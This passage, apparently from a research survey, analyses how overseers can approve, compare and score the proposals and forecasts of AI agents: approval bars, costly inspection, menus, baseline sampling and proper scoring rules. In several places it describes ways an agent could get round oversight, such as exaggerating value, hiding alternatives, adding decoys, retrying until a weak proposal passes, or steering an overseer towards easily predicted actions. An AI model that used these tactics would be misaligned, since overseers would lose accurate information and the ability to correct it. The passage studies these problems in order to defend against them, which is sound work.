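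A program that applies a fixed bar can keep this commitment more easily than a person with a deadline, and a person with approval fatigue may not enforce a bar at all. Doing nothing can also do harm, for instance when the agent is trying to end an outage. The overseer should then measure v as the improvement over letting the outage continue, which gives even a mediocre fix a high v and makes a refusal very harmful.

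### Paying to inspect the proposal

In the model, the overseer learns v for the proposed option without error. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption by imagining that each proposal comes with easily checked proof, such as a job applicant's CV. An AI agent's claim that a plan will save $100,000 is harder to check, and the agent may exaggerate.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent misreport values and lets the overseer pay c_i to learn v_i, the true value of option i. The overseer inspects the proposal and accepts it if v_i − c_i reaches a bar. Replacing each option's value with v_i − c_i, or with zero if the cost is higher, turns this into the original problem. With a suitable bar, the overseer therefore gets, on average, at least half the expected maximum of these adjusted values.

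Suppose a firm has 100 possible plans, each with an independent 1% chance of saving it 100 and otherwise worthless, and auditing a plan costs 5. The firm wouldn't audit any of them on its own, because the average saving from a plan is only 1. If an agent already knows which plans work, it can propose a good one, and the firm pays for a single audit. There is a 63% chance that at least one plan works, so the firm nets about 60 on average. This assumes that the agent stays silent when no plan works. If it sends a worthless proposal instead, the firm still pays for the audit.

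Now suppose an audit costs 100. The best plan is still worth 63 on average, but an audit now costs more than it can gain. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove an upper bound which implies that, against some agents, no rule in their model earns more than 1 on average. The guarantee of half the best option's value therefore no longer holds when inspection is expensive.

The overseer can inspect a single proposal and approve it only if it meets a threshold, or take the option with the highest average value without inspecting anything. If asking the agent is free, the overseer can work out which of these two policies has the higher expected value. That policy achieves at least a third of the expected value of the best rule possible given the costs. If all inspections cost the same, another rule achieves at least half.

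Inspection in this model reveals an option's true value, but an overseer reviewing an agent's action usually gets only a forecast of it. A single error can make the bar useless. Suppose one option in the uniform example is worth zero, but the overseer would estimate its value at 0.9, and it's the agent's favourite. With any bar up to 0.9, the agent will propose that option every time, and the overseer will approve it and get nothing.

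Some overseers list the kinds of action an agent may take, such as permitted commands, instead of assessing each proposal. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes a 2024 paper by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart on such rules. These rules can't guarantee any fixed share of the best option's value. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but a simple method finds one at least a third as good.

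### Setting the bar without knowing the options

An overseer needs some idea of what the agent is likely to find. A bar of 50 rejects everything if the plans save between 1 and 10, and it has almost no effect if they save thousands. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that, with a single agent, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee a fixed share of the best value.

The right bar also depends on how many options the agent considers. Suppose the overseer sets the bar at 0.725, expecting 10 options, but the agent looks at only three. All three fall below the bar 38% of the time, and the overseer gets 0.53 on average instead of the 0.66 that the right bar would give. If the agent looks at just one, the overseer gets 0.24, less than half of what they would get with no bar. If it looks at 100, the same bar gives 0.86, but a higher bar could give 0.97. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude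 that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much it likes its proposal.

AI agents can search much less than their overseers expect, as most of the assistants in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market did. An overseer who assumed n was the number of search results would have set the approval threshold too high.

One reason to stop early is that searching costs time and money. Kleinberg and Kleinberg have a second model for this, in which both sides start with the same list of possible options. Option i works with a known probability p_i, and the agent pays c_i to find out whether it does. The overseer applies the bar to

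v_i − c_i/p_i,

where c_i/p_i is the average cost of finding one success at those odds. For example, a plan that would save 100, costs 5 to test and works 10% of the time gets a score of 50. With a suitable bar, the overseer secures at least half of what they could have achieved by searching themselves, after subtracting the search costs in both cases. If the agent can test only a limited number of options, the guaranteed share falls to ½(1 − 1/e), or about 0.32.

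An overseer who makes many similar decisions can learn what threshold to set for approval. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work from 2024 in which the overseer tries different rules over many rounds and gradually approaches the best one. The results cover both agents that care only about the current round and agents that plan ahead, but require values to vary smoothly. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to hold back good proposals in the early rounds so that the overseer settles on a low threshold. The overseer's records are also skewed because they contain only the options the agent chose to propose.

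### Agents that do not respond to the rule

The guarantees depend on the agent proposing something that passes whenever it can. Suppose instead that it doesn't know about the bar, or ignores it, and proposes its favourite of the 10 uniform options. A bar of 0.725 then rejects 72.5% of the proposals without changing what the agent proposes, so the overseer gets 0.24 on average, compared with 0.50 if they had accepted everything.

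Letting the agent try again can fix this. If it moves on to its next favourite after each rejection, it eventually reaches the same option it would have proposed had it known the rule, and the overseer gets 0.83 again. However, the overseer has to review about 3.5 proposals per decision instead of one. The overseer also has to keep the same standard for approval throughout. If the overseer becomes more lenient after each rejection, the agent can keep proposing its favourite until the overseer approves it.

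The agent must also want approval. The model assumes it prefers any accepted proposal to none. An agent that would rather do nothing can propose something sure to be rejected, and no bar can make it offer anything better.

### Options that succeed or fail together

The guarantee also depends on the options' values being independent, but an agent's options are often variations on one idea. Suppose the agent can choose among ten clean-ups of the firm's computing systems, each more thorough than the last. The first always works and saves 1. Each later one saves twice as much as the one before, but works only half as often and only when the one before also works. The agent prefers the least thorough clean-up it can get approved.

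If the firm demands a saving of at least 8, the agent delivers exactly 8, but only one time in eight. The average saving is therefore 1, as it is for every other minimum the firm could set. A firm that could see which clean-ups worked and pick the best would save 5.5 on average, so delegation leaves it with 18% of that. With 100 clean-ups, the share would fall to about 2%.

The proof fails here because whenever an excellent clean-up works, a mediocre one that also meets the bar works too, and the agent can propose that instead. In the independent case, the overseer sometimes gets an excellent option because all the others have failed.

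### Proposals with several parts

A plan often combines several measures, and the overseer has to approve or reject the whole package. Recent work extends the model to such packages by adding up the values of their parts. For simple limits, such as "at most five measures" or "at most one from each department", Abdi and colleagues show that the overseer can secure half of the best package's value, up from the previous guarantee of a quarter. Their rule divides the measures into groups and sets a threshold and a limit for each group in advance.

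They use a small example to explain why groups are needed. The agent may choose any two of three measures. Two are safe and worth 1 each to the overseer, while the third is worth 12 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers the safe ones, so if the overseer accepts any pair, it proposes both and the overseer gets 2. If the overseer instead allows at most one safe measure, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and the overseer's average doubles to 4, out of a possible 4.75. Three quarters of the time, though, the overseer turns down a second safe measure and gets nothing in its place.

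Other limits are harder to handle, such as a fixed budget for measures with different costs. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that a gambler can't guarantee any fixed share of the best value under such limits in general, but that an overseer can. Unlike the gambler, who has to decide before seeing everything, the agent sees all the options before making its proposal. Banihashem and colleagues proved the first guarantee for the overseer in 2025, at about 0.11 of the best value. In *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised it to 0.414 and showed that no rule can guarantee more than about 0.481. They also proved that accepting any package whose total value clears a single bar guarantees 0.3.

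All these results assume that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts, so they don't cover measures that depend on one another, like the firm's move to cheaper storage. The overseer can still apply the original model by treating each complete plan as one option. But plans that share many parts tend to succeed or fail together, so the guarantee of one half may not hold.

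## Asking for alternatives or generating them

A bar can make the agent propose something better, but the overseer still sees only one option. To see more, the overseer can ask the agent for a menu of several options or get alternatives from another source. However, an agent that prefers plan A has a reason to leave plan B off its menu. The overseer can remove that reason by announcing a rule under which listing plan B never leaves the agent worse off.

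### What the agent gains by listing plan B

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, worked out the best rule of this kind. In their model, the agent knows which options are available and gives the overseer a list. It can leave options out but can't invent any, and the overseer sees both u and v for every option on the list. These values lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing is worth zero to both sides. The overseer chooses one option or none, following a rule that is fixed in advance and may involve chance.

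The bar in the delegated-choice model depends on the distribution of the options. Guo and Shmaya's overseer has no such information, as might happen when an agent takes on a new kind of task. They look for the rule with the lowest worst-case regret:

worst-case regret = max over possible option sets of [v of the best available option − expected v of the choice].

Let $100,000 count as 1, so that v(A) = ½ and v(B) = 1. The agent gets u(A) = 1 from plan A and u(B) = 0 from plan B. The firm doesn't know whether plan B exists.

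Suppose first that the agent may propose only one plan, and the firm approves plan A with probability p. If p is zero, the agent has nothing to lose by proposing plan B when it is available. But when plan A is the only plan, the firm gets nothing, a regret of ½. If p is above zero, an agent that has both plans proposes plan A. The firm then gets p/2 on average instead of 1, a regret of 1 − p/2, which is at least ½. So the firm risks a regret of at least ½, or $50,000, whatever p is. A plain bar at ½ keeps regret to at most ½ for every possible option set, so it is the best the firm can do with single proposals.

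Now suppose the agent may list both plans, and the firm announces this rule:

- If the agent lists only plan A, the firm approves it with probability ½.
- If the agent lists both plans, the firm tosses a coin between them.

The agent expects ½ in either case, so it loses nothing by listing plan B. If only plan A exists, the firm gets ¼ on average, when the best it could get is ½. If both plans exist, it gets ¾, when the best it could get is 1. The firm's regret is ¼, or $25,000, in both cases.

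If the firm approves plan A alone with probability p, it must choose plan A at least that often when plan B is also on the list, or the agent will leave plan B off. The two regrets are then (1 − p)/2 and p/2, and the larger is smallest at p = ½. Guo and Shmaya prove that some rule keeps regret at or below ¼ for every option set, and that no rule achieves a lower maximum.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof that menus add nothing doesn't apply to this rule, which chooses partly at random and relies on the overseer verifying every listed option. Without the randomness, worst-case regret with a menu is still ½.

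A menu helps less when the agent benefits from every option. If even plan B gave the agent a payoff of ½, the firm could approve plan A half the time, and the agent would do just as well by proposing plan B. Worst-case regret would then be ⅓ with single proposals and about 0.17 with a menu.

### Why the firm must sometimes choose plan A

When the agent lists both plans, the firm would do better to choose plan B. But if the firm always did so, the agent would get nothing from listing both plans and ½ from listing plan A alone, so it would stop listing plan B. The agent therefore lists plan B only because the firm sometimes turns that plan down.

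Guo and Shmaya also consider an overseer who can keep a promise to reject a proposal but not a promise to take the worse of two listed options. For this overseer, a menu is no better than a single proposal. An overseer who can keep neither promise gets only the agent's favourite option.

A manager would find it hard to explain a coin toss that gave up $50,000. A program could apply the rule and log its random draws so that others could check the odds. Guo and Shmaya suggest that an organisation can earn a reputation for honest randomising if outsiders can observe its past decisions. Those decisions can involve other agents and other kinds of project, so the overseer can have a reputation even when the current options are unfamiliar.

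The general rule approves any option worth at least ¾ if the agent lists it alone, and approves a less valuable one with probability

¼ / (1 − v).

These figures apply to agents that may gain nothing from some options. Under this formula, the overseer approves even a worthless option a quarter of the time. That is harmless in a model where no option is worse than doing nothing, but an AI agent's overseer would have to screen out damaging actions before using it.

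For a longer list, the overseer works out what the agent could have expected from proposing each option alone and promises the agent the highest of these amounts. The overseer then picks the odds that are best for themselves while keeping that promise. Adding poor options doesn't raise the promised amount, so the agent has no reason to pad the list.

### Why two options are enough

The overseer can limit the menu to two options and still guarantee a regret of at most ¼. One is the option the agent would have proposed alone, which determines how much the overseer has to promise, and the other is the overseer's favourite. The rule works for every option set, so it keeps regret to at most ¼ when these two are the whole set. The options the agent left out don't change the regret, because none of them is better for the overseer than the favourite.

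A longer list can sometimes still improve the result. Suppose a third plan, E, saves $90,000 and gives the agent 0.45. If the agent lists only plans A and B, the firm tosses its coin and saves $75,000 on average. If the agent lists all three, the firm can choose plan E with probability 10/11 and plan A with probability 1/11. The agent still expects ½, and the firm's average saving rises to about $86,000.

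To calculate these odds, the overseer has to know how much the agent gains from each plan. Guo and Shmaya leave to later research the case where the overseer doesn't know these gains (u). That case is more realistic for AI agents, whose preferences are hard to measure.

### Alternatives that the agent undersells

An agent required to list its alternatives could still misstate what they are worth. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies an overseer who must choose exactly one project and knows which projects exist, but relies on the agent to report their value. If the agent can claim anything, and the projects' payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, no rule does better on average than always choosing the first project.

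The overseer can do better if the agent must give evidence for claims of high value, so that it can understate a project's value but not exaggerate it. With two projects, the overseer can always allow the first and allow the second only if its reported value reaches a cutoff. The agent then chooses from the allowed projects. Understating a value can only remove a choice, so the agent has no reason to do it. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that a rule of this form is best for two projects.

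If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent's preferences are unrelated to them, the best cutoff is 0.5. The overseer then gets 0.56 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fixed choice and 0.67 for always choosing the better project. The gain is modest because the agent still makes the final choice.

### When the overseer knows what to expect

In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) also study an agent that can hide options but not misdescribe them. The overseer assigns a probability to each set of options the agent might have. Gan and Li assume these sets are nested, so a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can, and more.

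The overseer's rule then reduces to the payoff the agent can expect for each set of options it discloses. This payoff can't fall as the set grows, because the agent could hide the extra options. Gan and Li prove that the best rule divides the sets, ordered by size, into ranges. In some ranges the overseer takes its own best option from the disclosed set, subject to a minimum payoff for the agent. In the others, where taking that option from a larger set would leave the agent worse off, the overseer keeps the agent's payoff constant however much the agent discloses.

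Plans A and B are such a case. Let q be the probability that plan B exists, and suppose the firm promises the agent a payoff w whether it lists one plan or both. The firm then has to take plan A with probability w in either case, and its average value is

(1 − q) × w/2 + q × (1 − w/2) = q + w(½ − q).

If q is below ½, the best promise is w = 1, which means the firm takes plan A every time, even when it can see plan B. If q is above ½, the best promise is w = 0, and the firm refuses plan A in the hope that the agent has plan B. With q = 0.6, refusing plan A saves $60,000 on average, while Guo and Shmaya's coin toss saves $55,000. A firm that knows q therefore gives up some savings by using the coin toss, but the toss protects a firm that doesn't know q.

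Option sets may be nested when one agent just searches for longer than another. But two agents that sample different ideas will usually each find something the other missed, and Gan and Li's theorem doesn't cover that case.

Gan and Li also show that having more options that don't depend on the agent never hurts the overseer and may help. One reason is that an overseer with an alternative the agent dislikes can promise the agent less. The overseer can also fall back on such an option. Suppose the firm can find, without the agent's help, a plan that saves $40,000 and gives the agent no benefit. This plan replaces "do nothing" in Guo and Shmaya's model, so only savings between $40,000 and $100,000 are at stake. Worst-case regret falls from $50,000 to $30,000 with single proposals and from $25,000 to $15,000 with a menu.

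### Comparing the proposal with 59 samples

The overseer can get independent options by sampling them from a baseline distribution, a known source of ordinary actions such as a trusted model or past human practice. The agent does not influence which options are drawn.

Suppose the overseer compares the agent's proposal with n independent samples. Let ε be the unknown share of the baseline distribution that the overseer would prefer to the proposal. Each sample has a probability of 1 − ε of not being better, so the probability that none of them is better is

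(1 − ε)^n.

If more than 5% of the baseline distribution is better than the proposal, the probability that none of 59 samples from it is better is less than 0.95^59, or about 0.049. An overseer who prefers the proposal to all 59 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the distribution is better. The confidence level means that the test passes a proposal that falls short of this standard less than one time in 20, not that a particular proposal has a 95% chance of being good.

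Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula and use it to decide how many simulations to run. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for studying uncertainty, gives 59 runs for this case, or 93 if the engineer uses the second-highest result. Likewise, a proposal that loses to only one of 93 samples supports the same claim as one that beats all 59.

It takes 299 samples to show that at most 1% of the baseline is better, and 2,995 to show that at most 0.1% is.

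The test also rejects many good proposals. Even if only 1% of the baseline is better than the proposal, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 samples will beat it. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes the same conservatism in nuclear engineering, where the highest of 59 runs tends to lie well above the true 95th percentile.

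An agent that can retry may get a weak proposal through. If it submits 20 different proposals, each with exactly 5% of the baseline above it, and the overseer draws fresh samples each time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The agent must also commit to a proposal before the overseer draws the samples. Otherwise, it can tailor the proposal to beat those 59 samples.

The overseer's mistakes also weaken the result. If the overseer recognises a better sample only 80% of the time, a proposal that is worse than 5% of samples passes 9% of the time, and the overseer needs 74 samples to restore 95% confidence. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If the proposal contains a false claim that misleads the overseer in every comparison, more samples won't help.

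### Rare excellent options

The 59 samples limit the share of baseline plans that could be better than the proposal, but they don't show how much better those plans could be. Suppose one in 1,000 baseline plans would save the firm $1 million. The chance that 59 samples include one is only 6%, so plan B would probably pass the test and leave a regret of $900,000.

Knowing the most that any plan could save helps a little, because it limits the expected value of another sample. Suppose no plan can save more than $1 million, and at most 5% of the baseline beats plan B, which saves $100,000. One more sample would then improve on plan B by at most 0.05 × $900,000 = $45,000 on average, but the best plan could still save $900,000 more than plan B.

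The samples also give the overseer no information about plans that the baseline source never produces. A model trained on ordinary practice may never suggest an unusual plan that a more capable agent could find. In that case, the overseer could see the plan only if the agent included it in its own list of alternatives.

### Agents that choose among sampled actions

Developers already sample alternatives before each action, mainly to help agents complete more tasks. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, using agents that type commands into a computer. At every turn, one model generated several possible actions, and a second, more capable model chose which one to run.

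The researchers ran 89 tasks four times each. The stronger of two agents had a success rate of 73.3% on its own, 77.9% with four candidates per turn, and 76.7% with eight. The weaker agent's rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. Two candidates made almost no difference. The systems generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the agents did on their own.

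The selecting model was told to prefer actions that made real progress. It chose editing files and running tests more often than only reading, and the agents needed 40–50% fewer turns. For the stronger agent, most of the gain came from fewer runs that crashed or ran out of space for text, while the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer hardly changed. The chosen actions also tended to be longer and to chain several commands, which would give a human approver more to check at once.

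*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an agent's success depends on which model chooses among the alternatives. An agent using a small, 9-billion-parameter model solved 50.0% of a set of similar tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, picked from eight sampled commands at each step, success rose to 68.0%. When the small model picked from a list of its own commands, success reached only 51.0%. Good alternatives were often among the samples, but the small model couldn't reliably recognise them.

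Other studies also find that choosing is now harder than generating. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents often produce a correct run among several attempts but fail to select it. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise finds that the remaining room for improvement is in the selector. In both studies, the judge compares whole runs and can see what happened. An overseer approving a single action has the harder task of predicting the result. After Kang and colleagues trained the small model to judge better, most of the clear errors that remained were about what a command would do or whether it would work.

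Sampling alternatives at every step may be unnecessary. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested agents that sample several actions on a web page and then choose one by voting or by asking another model. The spread of the sampled actions predicted when this selection step would help. An overseer could use the same signal to decide when to compare a proposed action with alternatives.

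All these experiments measure whether agents finish their tasks. Eight samples are also far fewer than 59, so even if the judge always picks the best one, the same calculation shows only that at most 31% of the model's possible actions are better. Kang and colleagues warn that their results don't establish that the chosen commands are safe, and recommend keeping human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions.

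### Scoring actions separately or comparing them

An AI judge can score each action on its own, read the whole list and pick one, or compare the actions two at a time. Kang and colleagues tried all three methods with eight candidates and the small model as judge. Scoring actions separately did only slightly better than picking from a list, while comparing pairs raised success to 54.8%. Training the judge on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised success further, to 57.1%.

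Comparing every pair of eight candidates takes 28 calls to the judge, while scoring each one separately takes eight and judging them as a list takes one. The judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run when comparing pairs and 7,000 when scoring separately. Much of this output may be unnecessary. When the small judge named the better action without explaining why, its success rate rose and the total cost fell by about a fifth, but larger and smaller models did worse without the explanation.

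Separate scores can fail because they are too close together. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores an AI judge gave 180 agent runs on 36 tasks, each of which had both successful and failed runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. An overseer who set a passing score in that range would rely on tiny differences. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria help judges select better runs.

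Comparing alternatives, rather than scoring each one separately, can make it easier for the proposer to sway the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on answers with added features that appeal to a judge without improving quality, such as a more assertive tone. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of separate scores. Pairwise comparison may therefore work better when the alternatives are sampled from a neutral source than when they are written by an agent that favours one of them.

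### How alternatives change people's judgments

People also judge an option differently when they see another beside it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one.

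An overseer who sees only plan A can tell that it is well written and free of obvious errors, but may not know whether $50,000 is a large saving for a firm of that size. Seeing plan B would give them something to compare it with. Similarly, anyone can see that a dictionary's cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

People can also overlook alternatives that they already know about. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked people whether they would buy a video for $14.99. When the other choice was not to buy it, 75% said yes, but only 55% did when that choice also mentioned what they already knew, that they could keep the $14.99 for other purchases. An approval request could include a similar reminder, such as that the firm could use the same money or staff time for other things, even if nobody has worked out a specific alternative.

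Whoever writes the list of options can also exploit such comparisons. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that people choose an option more often when the list includes a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. To promote plan A, an agent could add a version of it that takes the same effort and saves less. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that decoys work mainly when numbers describe the options and often fail when people see pictures or try the products. Agents usually present plans in words and numbers, so the risk applies to them. The overseer in Guo and Shmaya's model would ignore a decoy, but only because they assume the overseer already knows what every option is worth.

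Alternatives don't help people who can't evaluate them, and the participants in Virk and Liu's survey struggled with technical ones. A list of alternatives may therefore be more useful if it describes the consequences of each option, such as its cost and what could go wrong, instead of the method.

A long menu may also lead an overseer to reject everything. Auster and Che (2025) model a person who wants to limit the worst regret they could feel and must decide which options to investigate before choosing one or walking away. As the number of options grows, this person often becomes more likely to walk away, because they fear investigating the wrong ones. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations can reduce this fear. But if the agent that wrote the menu also makes the recommendation, the overseer is again relying on that agent's judgment of which options deserve attention.

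## Rewarding honest forecasts about actions not taken

A list of options is of little use to an overseer who can't tell what each one would lead to. The overseer can ask an adviser, either a person or an AI system, to forecast the result of every option, and then choose. But the overseer sees only the result of the chosen action, so they can never check the other forecasts. An adviser rewarded for accuracy can therefore improve its score by steering the overseer towards the action whose result is easiest to predict.

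### Why accuracy scores reward steering

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If an action succeeds with probability p and the adviser forecasts r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero for an honest forecast and positive for any other. The second term measures how unpredictable the action is. If the adviser can't affect which action the overseer takes, the second term is fixed and an honest forecast gets the best score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

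Suppose action A succeeds 10% of the time and action B 60%, and the adviser knows this. If it reports both figures honestly, the overseer chooses B and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for B, the overseer chooses A and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie about B adds no penalty because the overseer never tries B. It lowers the overseer's chance of success from 60% to 10%, even though the adviser's only reason to prefer A is the scoring rule.

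The problem also affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each possible action, and the organiser cancels the scores for actions not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

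Hudson (2024) describes in *Joint Scoring Rules* how an AI system could come to behave like this without anyone intending it. For example, a developer who keeps the models with the best accuracy records may be selecting the ones that steer.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a single adviser makes the forecasts and the overseer always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast for the best action. Researchers have since found ways round this by changing how the overseer chooses, what the score measures or how many forecasters there are.

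### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the overseer choose at random, giving every action some chance. If the overseer takes action a with probability d(a), the adviser's score is

S = s(forecast for a, outcome) / d(a),

where s is any strictly proper scoring rule. The overseer scores the forecast for a only a fraction d(a) of the time, but the division makes up for this, as in importance weighting. On average, the adviser gets the same score as if the overseer had tried every action.

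Suppose the overseer takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. With reweighting, an honest adviser expects a penalty of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Reporting B at 5% adds (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30, so lying no longer helps the adviser. Randomising without reweighting would not be enough, because the honest adviser would expect a penalty of about 0.23 and the liar about 0.14.

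Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students neglect questions they know are unlikely to be marked, but they have reason to prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the assistant gives more weight to those rarely marked.

This method gives the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about every action, including the ones the overseer doesn't take. But the overseer sometimes has to take an action that looks worse. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't avoid this drawback, because experts have no reason to be accurate about an action that nobody will ever try.

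The smaller the chance of taking a bad action, the larger the payment if the overseer takes it. The score for an action with a one in 1,000 chance is multiplied by 1,000, so an overseer with a limited budget can't make the chance as small as they like. If the unweighted payment for an action could be as high as $1 and the budget is $100, the overseer must give that action at least a 1% chance. With more than 100 such actions, the overseer can't stay within the budget, because the chances would add up to more than 100%. Hudson points out that for AI advisers, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

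The overseer must also follow through on the random draw. Chen and colleagues call it "not credible" that a manager would knowingly hire the slower of two developers for the sake of good incentives.

Some later methods let the overseer choose without randomising. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. Each person is unsure what the overseer will decide, so they think any option might still be chosen. That uncertainty disappears for an option that everyone expects the overseer to reject. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), experts forecast an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For plan B, this might be an auditor's later estimate of the saving. The experts then have a reason to forecast the auditor's estimate honestly, but this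 helps only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### Paying the adviser for results

The overseer can instead reward the adviser according to how well the chosen action turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts its value. The overseer follows the recommendation, observes the value y and rewards the adviser by a rule set in advance. The simplest rule gives the adviser a fixed share of y, which is a reason to recommend the best action but not to forecast its value accurately.

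To get an honest forecast as well, the overseer can sell shares at a rising price. If the adviser forecasts a value of r, it receives r shares and pays r²/2 for them, so its score is

S = r × y − r²/2.

An adviser who expects the action to be worth m does best by reporting r = m, because each further share costs more than its expected worth. The expected score is then m²/2, which is highest for the best action. If success is worth 1, recommending action B and honestly reporting its 0.6 chance of success has an expected score of 0.18, while recommending action A honestly has one of 0.005. Exaggerating B's chance to 0.9 lowers B's expected score to 0.135.

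The method can reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. Suppose one plan is certain to save $50,000, while another is equally likely to save $100,000 or nothing. If the overseer cares only about the average saving, the adviser gains nothing by revealing which kind of plan it has recommended. It also gains nothing by giving the true probability of a particular outcome, such as data loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for such details would again make predictable actions more attractive. An overseer who dislikes risk can count large losses more heavily when measuring value, but still won't get a reliable forecast of how likely those losses are.

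The adviser also has no incentive to describe the options not taken accurately. The overseer has reason to believe that the recommended action is the best one the adviser knows of, but can't use the adviser's figures to check how much better it is than the alternatives.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if there are several advisers, in general none of them can be allowed to profit when the action goes badly. The overseer therefore can't let advisers bet against a project, as traders can in an ordinary market. Nor can the overseer pay advisers only for changing the overseer's mind, because a rule that strictly rewards honesty has to pay even those whose information turned out to be useless.

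Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that some outcomes could change the overseer's values or prevent honest reporting. The overseer doesn't need to list all their values beforehand, because rating the actual result is enough. But if an action lets the adviser tamper with that rating, the reward encourages tampering.

The adviser may also have its own reasons to prefer an action. Suppose it gets a private benefit of 0.1 whenever the overseer chooses A. Under the simple rule, it will recommend B only if its share of the extra 0.5 from B is more than 0.1, so the overseer must give it more than a fifth of the result. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests, which requires the overseer to know those interests.

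Sometimes the overseer can judge a recommendation without following it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores advice against an outcome that doesn't depend on the overseer's choice. Suppose an agent recommends that a firm rent a fixed number of servers for a year instead of paying by the hour. Whichever option the firm chooses, it will learn how much computing it needed and can work out what each option would have cost. This works only if the choice doesn't change how much computing the firm uses.

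### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the accuracy score but adds a second forecaster. Both forecast the result of every action, the overseer takes the action that looks best, and each forecaster's score is

S_i = s(own forecast) − average of s(the other forecasters' forecasts),

where s is a strictly proper scoring rule applied only to the chosen action. The scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only at another's expense.

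Under the Brier score, each forecaster's expected penalty contains the same term for unpredictability, p(1 − p). Subtracting one penalty from the other removes it. With two forecasters who report r₁ and r₂, the first one's expected score is

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

An easy action no longer gives either of them an advantage, because it is just as easy for the other.

In Hudson's main version, the overseer believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If one forecaster reports B at 5% and the other honestly reports 60%, the overseer chooses B and the liar loses about 0.30. If both report 5%, the overseer chooses A and both score zero, but either one could then gain 0.30 by honestly reporting 60% instead. A forecaster who exaggerates A to get the overseer to choose it loses to a rival who forecasts A honestly.

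Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the overseer takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. These forecasts cover the full range of possible outcomes, including the probability of data loss, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's payments can't elicit. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this.

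The forecasts for actions not taken are less reliable because forecasters may lose nothing by lying about them, though they don't gain either. In the example, either forecaster could forecast anything from 0% to 60% for A, and the other couldn't gain from the error. The logarithmic score is stricter because it gives an unlimited penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens. Under that score, the other forecaster could exploit a forecast of 0% for A by getting the overseer to try A.

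The overseer can make more of these forecasts reliable by sometimes choosing an action at random. Hudson shows that the random choice needs to include only actions the overseer would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities. The overseer can exclude dangerous actions, but the forecasters then have no strict incentive to describe those actions accurately.

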